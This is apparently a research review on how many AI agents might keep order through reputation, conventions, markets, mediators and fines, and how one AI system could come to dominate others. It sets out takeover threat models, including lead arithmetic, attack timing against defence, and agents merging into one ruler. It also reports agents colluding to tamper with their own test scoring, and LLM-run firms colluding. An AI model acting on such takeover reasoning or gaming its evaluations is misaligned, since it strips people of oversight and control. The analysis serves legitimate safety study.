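Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can still punish cheats if they share information. The next partner refuses to cooperate with a known cheat, so the calculation is the same as with a repeat partner. Foresight Institute points out that people depend on reputation because no contract can cover every situation. Custom fills the gaps, and few people will hire someone with a record of breaking agreements. Shame also restrains people, and their emotions often reveal their lies. AI agents may be able to fake their motives without these limits.

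A good record is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave when more is at stake. An agent could honestly complete a thousand trades worth a dollar each and then cheat on one worth a million, so a sensible reputation system would limit how much an agent can handle at each level of trust. Agents must also have a reason to use information about each other's past behavior. The rule-following learners in Tennant's experiment knew which partners had just defected and chose them anyway.

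### Conventions

Conventions are an easier kind of order to keep, since nobody gains by breaking them. Once everyone else drives on the left, each driver wants to do the same. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which language models formed conventions with nobody in charge. In most runs, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each copy chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the two letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The copies remembered their last five meetings, and the prompt did not tell them that they belonged to a larger group.

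With three of the four models, the whole population agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round. The groups' bias towards certain letters came from how agents reacted to their history. In a version with only the letters M and Q, Llama 3.1 agents that had failed to match twice returned to their first choice 85% of the time if it was M, but only 45% if it was Q. Testing individual agents with no history would have missed this bias.

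The researchers then added agents that always used a rival letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. In similar experiments with people, the figure was about 25%.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) later calculated, in *Indirect tipping*, that in large populations running on a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could overturn one convention, but reversing the change would take more than 63%. Attackers could sometimes succeed with fewer agents by first moving the group to a third convention, though fewer than 10% of such detours reduced the total needed. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on a network in which a few had many connections. The median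 share of attackers needed was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were scattered at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions.

Barrie and Törnberg object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and repeated the known result. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models, when asked, described playing a single opponent. Models repeating the known result should also have kept an established convention, but small groups could overturn one, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any outside pressure. This defends the findings on bias and tipping well, but agreement itself is less impressive because very simple programs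 also reach it in this game.

The agents had no stake in which letter won, so the experiments provide little evidence about rules that some agents would profit from breaking. Order among agents can also be bad for people. Passaro and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of their own test. This led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

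### Property, contracts and agent economies

Property law settles who controls something before anyone bargains over it. Suppose the farm agent would gain $6,000 by pumping during a dry week, and the fish agent would lose $10,000. If the farm agent owns the water, the fish agent can pay it $8,000 to leave the pumps off. If the fish agent owns the water, the farm agent won't offer enough to buy it, because pumping would gain it only $6,000. As long as bargaining costs little, the water stays in the river either way, and ownership determines only whether the fish agent has to pay.

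Software could make bargaining much cheaper. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, imagine agents that negotiate permission, credit and payment for artists and for those who want to use their work. AI companies and copyright owners had made about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, but a photograph worth 20 cents to an AI company would not justify a lawyer's fee. Two agents might agree on a price for it at almost no cost. Jurcys and Fenwick warn that such markets could still suffer from miscoordination, conflict and collusion, so they want legal rules, technical standards and human institutions to supervise them.

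*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two assistants trying to book the same hotel for the same date. One user cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. One assistant could give way in return for a payment, which it could then spend on something its user wants more. The assistants can make this trade without agreeing on what makes a good holiday.

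But better assistants tend to win better deals, and constant automated bargaining could turn small advantages into large inequalities. Speed is also a risk, since trading programs probably caused the "flash crash" of 2010, when markets plunged too fast for people to intervene. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest partly separating agent markets from the human economy, perhaps with a special currency. Someone would have to organise this, since no single company or user controls how closely the two economies connect. Otherwise, the researchers expect a large agent economy to emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human one.

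### Overlapping institutions

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that order doesn't require a shared ethics. The paper compares society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are the conventions, laws and courts that let them live together. For example, members of a legislature can disagree about almost everything and still pass laws, because they follow the same procedures.

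Leibo and colleagues recommend that AI systems know more about their setting, keep learning from feedback, and follow norms that each community can adjust. A comedy-writing assistant and a technical support assistant might run on the same model but need different rules about rude jokes. Users, app developers, platforms, regulators and others would have overlapping authority, an arrangement known as polycentric governance. If one made a mistake, the others could limit the damage.

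This approach doesn't require choosing one value system for every agent, but the agents must still accept the procedures. Some may accept a court's authority, while others obey only because disobeying would be worse for them. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that coercion can secure some of this compliance, and cite the federal government's enforcement of school desegregation in the United States. But the federal government was far stronger than the communities that resisted it. Foresight Institute points to the checks and balances in the US Constitution, but these divide power within a government that stands above its citizens, so they are weaker evidence that powerful agents could keep order with no government at all.

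In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a more detailed system. They think general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. Safety would then depend on how the network runs as well as on each agent's values. The system's four layers of protection are market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when activity became dangerous, and AI judges would check whether an agent had fulfilled a contract.

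If each of four layers missed 10% of dangerous actions, and their failures were independent, one dangerous action in 10,000 would get past all four. But if the layers relied on similar models with the same blind spot, as many as one in ten could get through. The scheme also gives great power to whoever keeps the central register of identities, because an agent removed from it could no longer trade. Several registers would spread this power, but an agent removed from one for cheating might join another.

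### Does competition wear values away?

In a world of many agents, developers can learn from a flawed agent and build a better one, and the other agents may be able to contain one that turns dangerous, as long as attack isn't much easier than defence. Pessimists reply that competition will gradually favour agents that care only about growth, even if most agents start with good values.

Suppose two groups of agents start with equal resources. One reinvests everything it earns and doubles in size each year. The other gives a tenth of its income to people and grows by 90% a year. After 50 years, the generous group has only about 7% of the total. It is still vastly richer than at the start, so its values haven't disappeared, but they may have little influence if the other group can outbid it or take what it owns.

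Generous agents could respond by reinvesting everything now and giving later. Competition would then not favour the selfish group, because both groups would behave the same way. But the generous agents would have to keep their values while they waited, and those values might change as the agents learned from others and built successors. Even random changes would endanger people, since most possible values give human welfare little weight.

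Values can also survive if they are profitable. Customers may prefer an honest agent, and an agent with a good reputation can make deals that others can't. Safety is harder to sell when buyers cannot see it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents may drive out careful ones. They suggest certificates that let safe agents charge more, but admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

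A common rule would remove the disadvantage of generosity. If every agent had to give away a tenth of its income, none would fall behind by doing so. But an agent that evaded the rule would grow faster than the rest. Starting with 1% of all resources, at the growth rates above, it would match all the others combined after about 90 years. The others could take decades to notice and still stop it, if they could agree to act while they were still stronger.

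## How could one AI system come to dominate the others?

One AI system could dominate the others by outgrowing them, by defeating them, or by taking control with the consent of those systems or of people. These routes can combine, because a system that has outgrown the others is more likely to win a fight or to get the top position in a deal. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world, though a system with such a lead might never use it.

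### Outgrowing the rest

A head start matters more when AI systems are growing faster. Suppose two systems develop in the same way, one L months behind the other, and let "power" mean whatever decides disputes between them. If power doubles every T months, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as powerful as the other system.

| Power doubles every | Doublings in four months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
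| Four months | 1 | 2 times |
| Month | 4 | 16 times |
| Two weeks | About 8.7 | About 400 times |

The leader's relative advantage stays the same as long as the doubling time does. If each system instead added 10 units of power a month, a leader with a four-month head start would be ahead by 100 to 60 after ten months but only by 1,000 to 960 after a hundred. If the doubling time shortens, the relative advantage grows. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, quotes an example from Bostrom in which a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that mostly improves itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. With a six-month lead, the first project would reach superintelligence three months before the second had an AI that mostly improved itself.

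This arithmetic treats power as a single quantity. A system that is 400 times better at software research doesn't have 400 times as many chips, power stations or allies, and it may have to buy electricity from a rival. It could use its research skill to acquire these things, but that takes time. Wu points out in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), that more than six years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb, and that the United States did not take over the world when it was the only country with the bomb. Bostrom replies to such cases that human organisations hold back because of limited ambitions, uncertainty and internal disagreement, which might not restrain an AI system.

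A leader also has to stop its advances from spreading. They could spread, as Hanson expected, when staff change jobs, companies sell what they build, or rivals study a released model. Bostrom thought an AI system might keep secrets better than a company does, since its parts would share its goals and have no reason to leak. But today's AI companies are still run by people, who can leak secrets.

### How close are the leading developers?

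So far, the evidence on diffusion favours Hanson. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These were the six highest-scoring developers in its June 2026 table.

| Developer | Best model's score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | 161.0 |
| Google | 155.1 |
| Meta | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | 152.7 |

The gap between the top two scores is far too small to be meaningful, because the margin of error on OpenAI's score runs from about 158 to 170. All six developers had passed GPT-5's score of 150, which was the highest in August 2025.

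GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. This count seems to include cases where a company replaced its own model at the top, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.4 Pro, so companies hold the lead for longer than these figures suggest. On a different index, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second in early September, and Meta was the third-ranked developer.

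Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a furniture assembly test. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, and that every model at the frontier since then has been American.

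These scores measure how well models do on tests. They don't account for how many copies a developer can run or for its unreleased models. They also come from a period when people did much of the research.

### What automated research could change

If AI systems took over AI research, a small lead could become a large one. Suppose power doubles every four months and the leader is four months ahead, so it is twice as powerful as its rival. The leader then automates its research, and its power starts doubling every two weeks. When the rival does the same four months later, the leader is about 400 times as powerful.

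But suppose the burst lasts only a month, perhaps because there aren't enough chips for experiments. The leader's power quadruples, then goes back to doubling every four months. Its advantage peaks at nearly 7 times the rival's power just before the rival automates, and falls back to twice the rival's power once the rival has had its own burst. Today's scores are equally close in both cases, so we can't tell from them which is more likely. That depends on how long rapid growth could continue and whether rivals could copy the leader's research system. Even if the burst is short, the leader is unusually strong compared with its rival for several months.

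### Attacking before others can defend

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model what a leader could do with such a period. The leader needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the rival needs some time to prepare a defence that would stop it. The rival reaches the stage where it can start preparing later than the leader does. In the simplest version, the leader ends up alone if

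attack time < lag + defence time.

Both systems take equally long to reach this stage, so only the lag between them matters. How much stronger the leader is makes no difference, because any attack succeeds if no defence is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore reject Bostrom's claim that accelerating growth favours a single winner, though they accept that the acceleration could matter if an attack's chance of success depended on relative strength.

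Faster progress can still matter indirectly, by shortening the preparations. Suppose the leader needs 200 days to prepare an attack, and a rival 120 days behind needs 50 days to prepare a defence. The defence is ready on day 170, 30 days before the attack. If better AI makes both preparations ten times faster but the lag stays the same, the attack comes on day 20 and the defence isn't ready until day 125. A four-month lag, which looks short in a ranking of models, would be decisive if an attack took only a month to prepare.

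Attackers may also have an advantage in cyberspace, at least when neither side has invested much. If a system has 100 security flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the one the attacker found. The defender is safe only once it has found and fixed nearly all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest giving defenders a head start, for instance with tools that find and repair flaws automatically.

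The model covers only a narrow kind of conflict, because it assumes that an attack can permanently disable a rival and that the two systems can't strike a deal. The first assumption would be difficult to meet if the rival had hidden backups. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the second by citing private information and unenforceable promises, which Fearon gives as reasons for war.

### When weapons are decisive

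If both sides are ready to fight, the outcome depends on their relative strength. Economists often use a formula that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, credits to Gordon Tullock. If A puts effort a into a fight and B puts in b, A wins with probability

a^m / (a^m + b^m).

The number m measures how decisive an advantage is. Suppose A has 2 units of resources and B has 1, both use everything they have, and the winner takes all 3.

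| m | A's chance of winning | A's average holdings after the fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 2.67 |

A starts with 2 units, so on average it loses by fighting if m is below 1 and gains if m is above 1. As m grows without limit, the larger force always wins.

With more than two agents, a high m also gives the weak a reason to attack. Suppose three agents have 1 unit each and m is 3. An agent that attacks one rival and then the other has a 4/9 chance of winning all 3 units, so attacking is worth 1.33 units on average. If it waits while the other two fight, it has only a 1/9 chance of beating the winner, who then has 2 units, so waiting is worth 0.33. If m is 0.5, waiting is worth more than attacking, at 1.24 units compared with 0.88.

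*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) proves a general version of this for rulers of neighbouring kingdoms. If there are at least three kingdoms, m is above 1 and war destroys no resources, every ruler keeps attacking as long as it has an opponent, and one ruler always ends up with everything. When m is below 1, peace is possible but not guaranteed. Small losses from war change little, but large enough losses prevent all wars. In the example with 2 units against 1 and m at 3, the stronger side gains from fighting only if the war destroys less than a quarter of the total resources.

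*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) presents a related model in which agents divide their effort between fighting and producing. It concludes that order without a ruler can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise that order breaks down into either a hierarchy or formless disorder, so decisive weapons don't always produce a ruler.

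These results treat each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, finds that anarchy can be stable even when m is well above 1 if each side is a group whose members would each rather leave the fighting to the others (a collective action problem). Thousands of copies of an AI system that all care about the same outcome might not have this problem. If they don't, Hirshleifer's less hopeful result would fit them better than it fits human armies.

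The formula may exaggerate the pressure to arm. Under it, if neither side spends anything on fighting, the first to spend even a little is certain to win, so disarmament is never an equilibrium. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper offers an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts. In one of its examples, two unarmed sides share a prize of 100 and get 50 each. A side that spent 10 on weapons would raise its chance of winning to about 60%, but would be left with slightly less than 50 on average after paying for them, so neither arms. Hirshleifer thought this version suited conflicts with poor information, victors who tire, or places to hide, which an AI system with backups in many countries would have.

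Nobody knows what m would be in a conflict between AI systems. Dziubiński and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons made war between states more destructive and also lowered m, because a small arsenal can deter a much larger country. Software might raise m, since an attack that works on one copy of a system may work on every copy.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

A system that could win might still not attack if it would lose too much by failing. Suppose it values victory at 100, continued peace at 60, and the outcome of a failed attack at 50. Attacking is then worth 50 + 50p, where p is the chance of success, so the system attacks if p is above 20%. If its rivals would respond to a failed attack by destroying everything it has, attacking is worth only 100p, and p must be above 60%. A milder penalty, such as refusing to trade with the attacker, would also raise the threshold if the attacker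 needed the trade.

An AI system is less likely to dominate the others if it has more rivals. A leader with a 90% chance of defeating each opponent has a 59% chance of defeating all five opponents and a 35% chance of defeating all ten, if the fights are independent. It would also have to divide its resources among the fights. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several powers would probably be safer for humanity than one, but they hesitate to recommend creating more AI projects. More projects make it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous systems, or to detect and disable the ones that exist.

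They also find that an agent is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is the leader, because a stronger rival might strike while the agent is preparing. In the bargaining model, by contrast, uncertainty about strength is a cause of war. Both results can be right, because openness about strength helps agents that can make deals, while agents that can't may be safer if each is unsure whether it is the leader.

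In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to achieving it. The threat is believable if the state making it expects to lose everything once the project succeeds. It also works only if rivals can recognise such a project in time and reach the computers it runs on. A four-month burst of automated research might be over before rivals were sure what it was, and a system spread across many data centres would be hard to stop. Acting on a false alarm could also start a war, which the threat was meant to prevent.

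### Taking control by agreement

The prospect of such a war could also lead agents to accept a single ruler voluntarily. If the three equal agents from the earlier example, with m at 3, went to war and each fight destroyed a tenth of the two sides' combined resources, the last survivor would have 2.52 of the original 3 units after two fights. Each agent would have a one-in-three chance of being that survivor, so each would get 0.84 units on average. All three would do better to merge into one system that used a full unit for each agent's goals, if they could make the merger binding in one of the ways described earlier. A stronger agent would demand a larger share, so a system that was already well ahead could come to dominate the merged one without fighting.

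People could also put one system in charge without meaning to. Suppose a developer's agent is slightly cheaper and more reliable than the others, so power companies, ports and banks each choose it. If its copies share a goal, they could eventually control most of an economy, even though each customer gave them only one company to run. Rivals who had threatened to sabotage any bid for dominance might never have a clear point at which to act.

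## Could a central system coordinate agents that disagree?

A central system could coordinate many agents that disagree, often without changing what any of them wants. In some disputes it only has to give advice, but in others it must punish agents or make decisions for them. In those cases it needs to know much more about what the agents value, and the agents who disagree have more reason to resist.

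### Giving advice

In the game of Chicken described earlier, two agents get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, they average about 4.67 each.

Suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only A dares, or only B dares. It tells each agent only its own part. If both obey, they never crash, and each averages (6 + 7 + 2) / 3 = 5.

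Neither agent gains by disobeying alone. If the mediator tells A to dare, A knows B was told to swerve, so A gets 7 by daring and only 6 by swerving. If the mediator tells A to swerve, B is equally likely to swerve or dare. A then averages (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 by swerving and (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5 by daring.

Aumann (1974) introduced such arrangements, now called correlated equilibria, in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. Forges and Ray (2024) explain in their review, *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*, that Aumann's own example gave each player a third action but led to the same average of 5. In Chicken, the mediator could raise the average to 5.25 by recommending that both swerve half the time and choosing each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. It can't raise the average further, because an agent told to swerve would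 then do better by daring.

The mediator has to hide each agent's instructions from the other. If A could see B's instructions, A would dare whenever B was told to swerve. With the original odds, A would then average 5.33 and B only 3.67. The agents don't need to share values with the mediator or with each other, but they must trust the mediator to keep to the odds it announced.

Advice doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent does better by defecting whatever it expects the other to do. It also can't make both sides better off when their interests are completely opposed. Forges and Ray cite a standard market model in which firms choose how much to produce. Its only correlated equilibrium is the one the firms would reach without advice, so an adviser with no other power couldn't get them to form a cartel. They also report that in laboratory experiments, the vast majority of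 people follow a mediator's advice when experimenters invite them to, though it is hard to tell why.

### Handing over the decision

A mediator can do more if agents let it act for them. Suppose each agent in a prisoner's dilemma can either choose its own move or let a mediator choose, and the mediator's plan is public. If both agents let the mediator choose, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that agent.

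If B has handed over its choice, A gets 3 by doing the same and at most 1 by choosing for itself. If B hasn't, A gets the same by handing over its choice as by defecting. So A never does worse by handing over its choice than by keeping it. This resembles the matching programs described earlier, except that the agents only have to read the mediator's plan, not each other's code.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such mediators with six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. It compared them with repeated play, records of each partner's past behaviour, and contracts in which players agree to pay each other depending on how they act. Without any of these mechanisms, all six models consistently defected. Mediators and contracts produced the most cooperation. Repeated play was much less effective when partners changed. Cooperation increased in a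 simulated population where higher-earning models spread.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give that cooperator 2 points. A lone defector would then keep 2 of its 4 points, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. An agent that cooperated with a defector would get 2, more than the 1 it would get by defecting too. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other agent does, provided somebody can enforce the contract.

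The models mostly justified their choices by citing their own payoffs. The experiment therefore tests whether self-interested agents will use a mediator, but not whether agents with opposed ethics would agree on one.

### Punishing defection

A central controller can fine agents that never signed a contract. As with the bonds described earlier, the penalty must be larger when more defectors escape detection. An agent gains 1 by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so if the controller catches a defector with probability q and fines it f, the fine deters defection when qf is at least 1. If the controller catches only a quarter of defectors, the fine must be at least 4.

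If the controller sometimes fines cooperators by mistake, it needs larger fines to deter defection. For example, if it catches a quarter of defectors but also wrongly fines 5% of cooperators, defecting raises the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must rise to 5 points. Cooperators then lose an average of a quarter of a point per round.

A fine also can't take more than an agent has. If an agent could gain 100 points from one large fraud but has only 50 to lose, no fine will deter it, even if the controller is certain to catch it.

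Fines cannot deter an agent that values a forbidden act without limit. Suppose the fish agent would give up any amount of money or computing power to save a species, and the only way to save it is to break into the farm's pumps. Any fine takes away something the agent values less than the species, so it will break in as long as it has some chance of success. Such an agent doesn't fit ordinary expected utility theory, in which every outcome has a finite value, but an agent that put an enormous finite value on the species would behave in much the same way.

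The controller could threaten to kill more fish than the agent saved. That might deter an agent that cares about the total number of fish, but not one that cares only about doing its own duty. The controller would also have to be willing to do something terrible. If it can't deter the agent, it has to prevent the act, for instance by locking the pumps, or give the agent what it wants.

### Fines in experiments

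Agents can also punish each other without a controller, but the punisher usually has to give something up, so each would rather leave it to another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in groups of seven agents playing a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so in a group of seven, an agent got back about 0.23 of each token it gave. Before each round, agents chose between a group without sanctions and one where members could spend a token to deduct 3 tokens from another member or give it 1.

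Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always chose the group with sanctions. Those running on o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, contributed 5.4 and chose it only 28% of the time. People in a similar experiment had contributed 18.3, but they punished more often than they rewarded, whereas the Llama agents gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make the Llama agents contribute, or they may have been inclined to cooperate anyway. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because agents chose which group to join.

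*Institutional AI* describes a test of central punishment in which two language models run firms that sell the same two products. Each firm makes one of the products more cheaply. The firms can compete in both markets or collude by leaving each other a near-monopoly in one. The researchers ran the test 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a prompt that banned collusion, and a program that monitored sales and imposed fines.

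| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written ban only | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and fines | 5.6% |

Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and could rise to 100%, and the program could suspend a persistent offender. Firms could earn relief by competing again. The researchers relied on the same reasoning about the chance and size of a fine, but they chose the penalties by testing several versions before the main runs. The written ban did little, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Pairs of different models responded to fines much as identical pairs did.

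The program imposed 427 fines, and only 9 of the 90 runs passed without a warning, fine or suspension. It looked for the same patterns of specialisation and market concentration that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms may have learned to avoid those patterns while still limiting competition in other ways. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines could explain part of that. Both firms wanted only profit, so the results are good evidence that fines can restrain agents that care about money, but they don't show whether fines would restrain agents that value a forbidden act for its own sake.

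### Getting honest answers

To decide what agents do, a controller has to learn what they want. Asking them is risky, because they may lie to influence the decision. Suppose the farm agent and the fish agent rank three plans for the reservoir: a farm plan, a fish plan, and a sale of the water to a distant city. Each agent puts its own plan first, the other agent's plan second, and the sale last.

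The controller gives 2 points to each agent's first choice and 1 to its second. If plans tie, the cheapest wins. Selling the water to the city costs least, followed by the farm plan. If both agents are honest, the farm and fish plans get 3 points each, and the farm plan wins because it is cheaper. But the fish agent can lie by ranking the sale second, and the fish plan then wins by 3 points to 2. If the farm agent expects this and also ranks the sale second, all three plans get 2 points, and the water goes to the city, which neither agent wanted.

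A better voting rule wouldn't, in general, stop agents from gaining by lying about their preferences. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about rules that use agents' rankings to choose among three or more options, without drawing lots. If every option can win and agents can have any rankings, then either one agent always gets its favourite or some agent can sometimes gain by lying.

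The theorem doesn't apply if the controller knows enough about the form of the agents' preferences. Suppose three agents ideally want 20, 40 and 90 units of pumping, and each wants the result as close as possible to its ideal. If the controller always chooses the middle figure, the third agent gains nothing by claiming to want 200, and the first gains nothing by claiming to want none, because the middle figure is still 40. This method relies on placing the options on a single scale, which isn't possible for many ethical disagreements.

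Payments can also encourage honesty, but they create another problem. Suppose the fish agent wants to buy water from the farm agent. The farm agent values the water at 0 or 8 and the fish agent values it at 2 or 10, each with equal chance, and neither knows the other's value. The sale should happen unless the farm agent values the water at 8 and the fish agent values it at 2. In the four equally likely cases, the gains from trade are 10, 2, 2 and 0, an average of 3.5.

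A fish agent that values the water at 10 could claim to value it at 2. It would then get the water half the time, when the farm agent values it at 0, and would pay no more than 2, since an agent that really valued the water at 2 would refuse to pay more. The lie would gain it at least 8 half the time, or at least 4 on average, so it will be honest only if honesty gains it at least as much. By the same reasoning, a farm agent that values the water at 0 must gain at least 4 on average, or it will claim to value it at 8. Each agent has a reason to lie half the time, so each needs an average gain of at least 2 overall. Together they need at least 4, but trade produces an average of only 3.5.

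In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general limit on trade between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for the item. Each value could fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap. Under these conditions, no scheme can bring about every worthwhile trade while also being voluntary, giving both sides an incentive to be honest and needing no outside money.

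A controller that can force agents to take part can cover the shortfall by charging them a fee. In the example, a fee of 0.25 per agent would cover the missing half point. But a fish agent that valued the water at 2 might then be worse off than with no controller.

Both theorems depend on agents knowing things about themselves that the controller doesn't. A controller that could read an agent's values in its code wouldn't need to ask about them, but today's neural networks are too hard to read for this. Even honest answers might not help much, since Zhou and Ackerman found that the outcomes language models say they prefer don't reliably affect how well the models work.

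### Knowledge spread among many agents

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planning would be difficult even if everyone were honest. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which field will wilt by tomorrow, and whoever has it may not think to report it. Prices let people act on such knowledge without sending it to a planner. If a pipe bursts and the price of water rises, all users have a reason to save water, even if they don't know about the pipe.

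An AI controller could process far more reports than the planners Hayek had in mind. But the agents it directed would also know more and change their plans faster. Prices have a weakness too, since they reflect only the preferences of those who can pay. An agent that represents fish but has no money can't affect the price of water, however much it values the river.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising teams of language-model agents that had the same tools and similar computing budgets. In centralised teams, an orchestrator agent divided up the task and checked the others' work. In decentralised teams, the agents discussed the task together. In independent teams, they worked separately, and the system simply joined their answers together. The table shows how each type of team scored compared with a single agent.

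| Task | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Office work | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

The orchestrator helped most in financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, and centralised teams wasted effort on unnecessary subtasks. For example, one agent looked up a recipe and another checked the supplies, when the agent doing the crafting could have done both itself. Agents that discussed the work as equals did better than those with an orchestrator on three of the four tasks.

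Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These figures make central control look more valuable than the scores do. They are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, and the teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. The agents in each team also shared one goal, so the results are relevant to Hayek's problem but not to disagreement about values.

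### Weighing one agent's values against another's

Even a controller that knew exactly what every agent wanted would have to decide how much weight to give each agent's wishes. The economist John Harsanyi gave a partial answer in 1955. He assumed that the controller and all the agents maximise expected utility and agree on the probabilities, and that the controller is indifferent between two options whenever every agent is. He proved that the controller must then rank options by a weighted sum of the agents' utilities.

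Suppose a farm plan is worth 10 to the farm agent and 0 to the fish agent, while a compromise is worth 6 to each. If each agent has 50% of the weight, the compromise wins by 6 to 5. If the farm agent has 70%, the farm plan wins by 7 to 6. The choice depends on the weights, which the theorem doesn't determine.

Giving the agents equal weights doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on the scale of each agent's utility function. Doubling every number in the farm agent's utility function changes none of its choices, but it makes the farm plan worth 20 in total and the compromise 18. The controller could put every agent on the same scale, with 1 for its best outcome and 0 for its worst. But an agent that hardly cared which outcome it got would then count as much as one that cared intensely. If each copy of an agent had its own weight, agents would also have a reason to copy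 themselves.

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose instead that the farm agent thinks next year has an 80% chance of being dry and the fish agent thinks the chance is 20%. The controller has one unit of water to allocate, and each agent's utility equals its share. A guaranteed half gives each agent a utility of 0.5. If the farm agent gets all the water in a dry year and the fish agent gets all of it in a wet one, each expects a utility of 0.8, so both prefer that deal.

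*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) and Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) both analyse such cases. To capture all such gains, the controller must shift weight over time towards whichever party predicted events better. It does this by multiplying each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. If the two agents start with equal weights and the year is dry, their weights become 80% and 20%. After a second dry year with the same forecasts, they are 94% and 6%.

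The fish agent would then have lost nearly all its influence because of inaccurate weather forecasts, even though the fish need the river as much as before. A controller with fixed weights would avoid this, but it would have to refuse a deal that both agents wanted at the start.

### What a dissenter has reason to accept

An agent that thinks the controller's decision is wrong may still have reason to obey if it expects to do worse by fighting. In the earlier example of two players dividing $100, a player with a 90% chance of winning could expect $70 from a fight. A controller that needed this player's consent would have to offer it more than $70, even if an even split seemed fairer. A system that every agent has reason to join therefore preserves much of the existing inequality. A more powerful controller could impose the even split, but the stronger player would then obey only because it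 had to.

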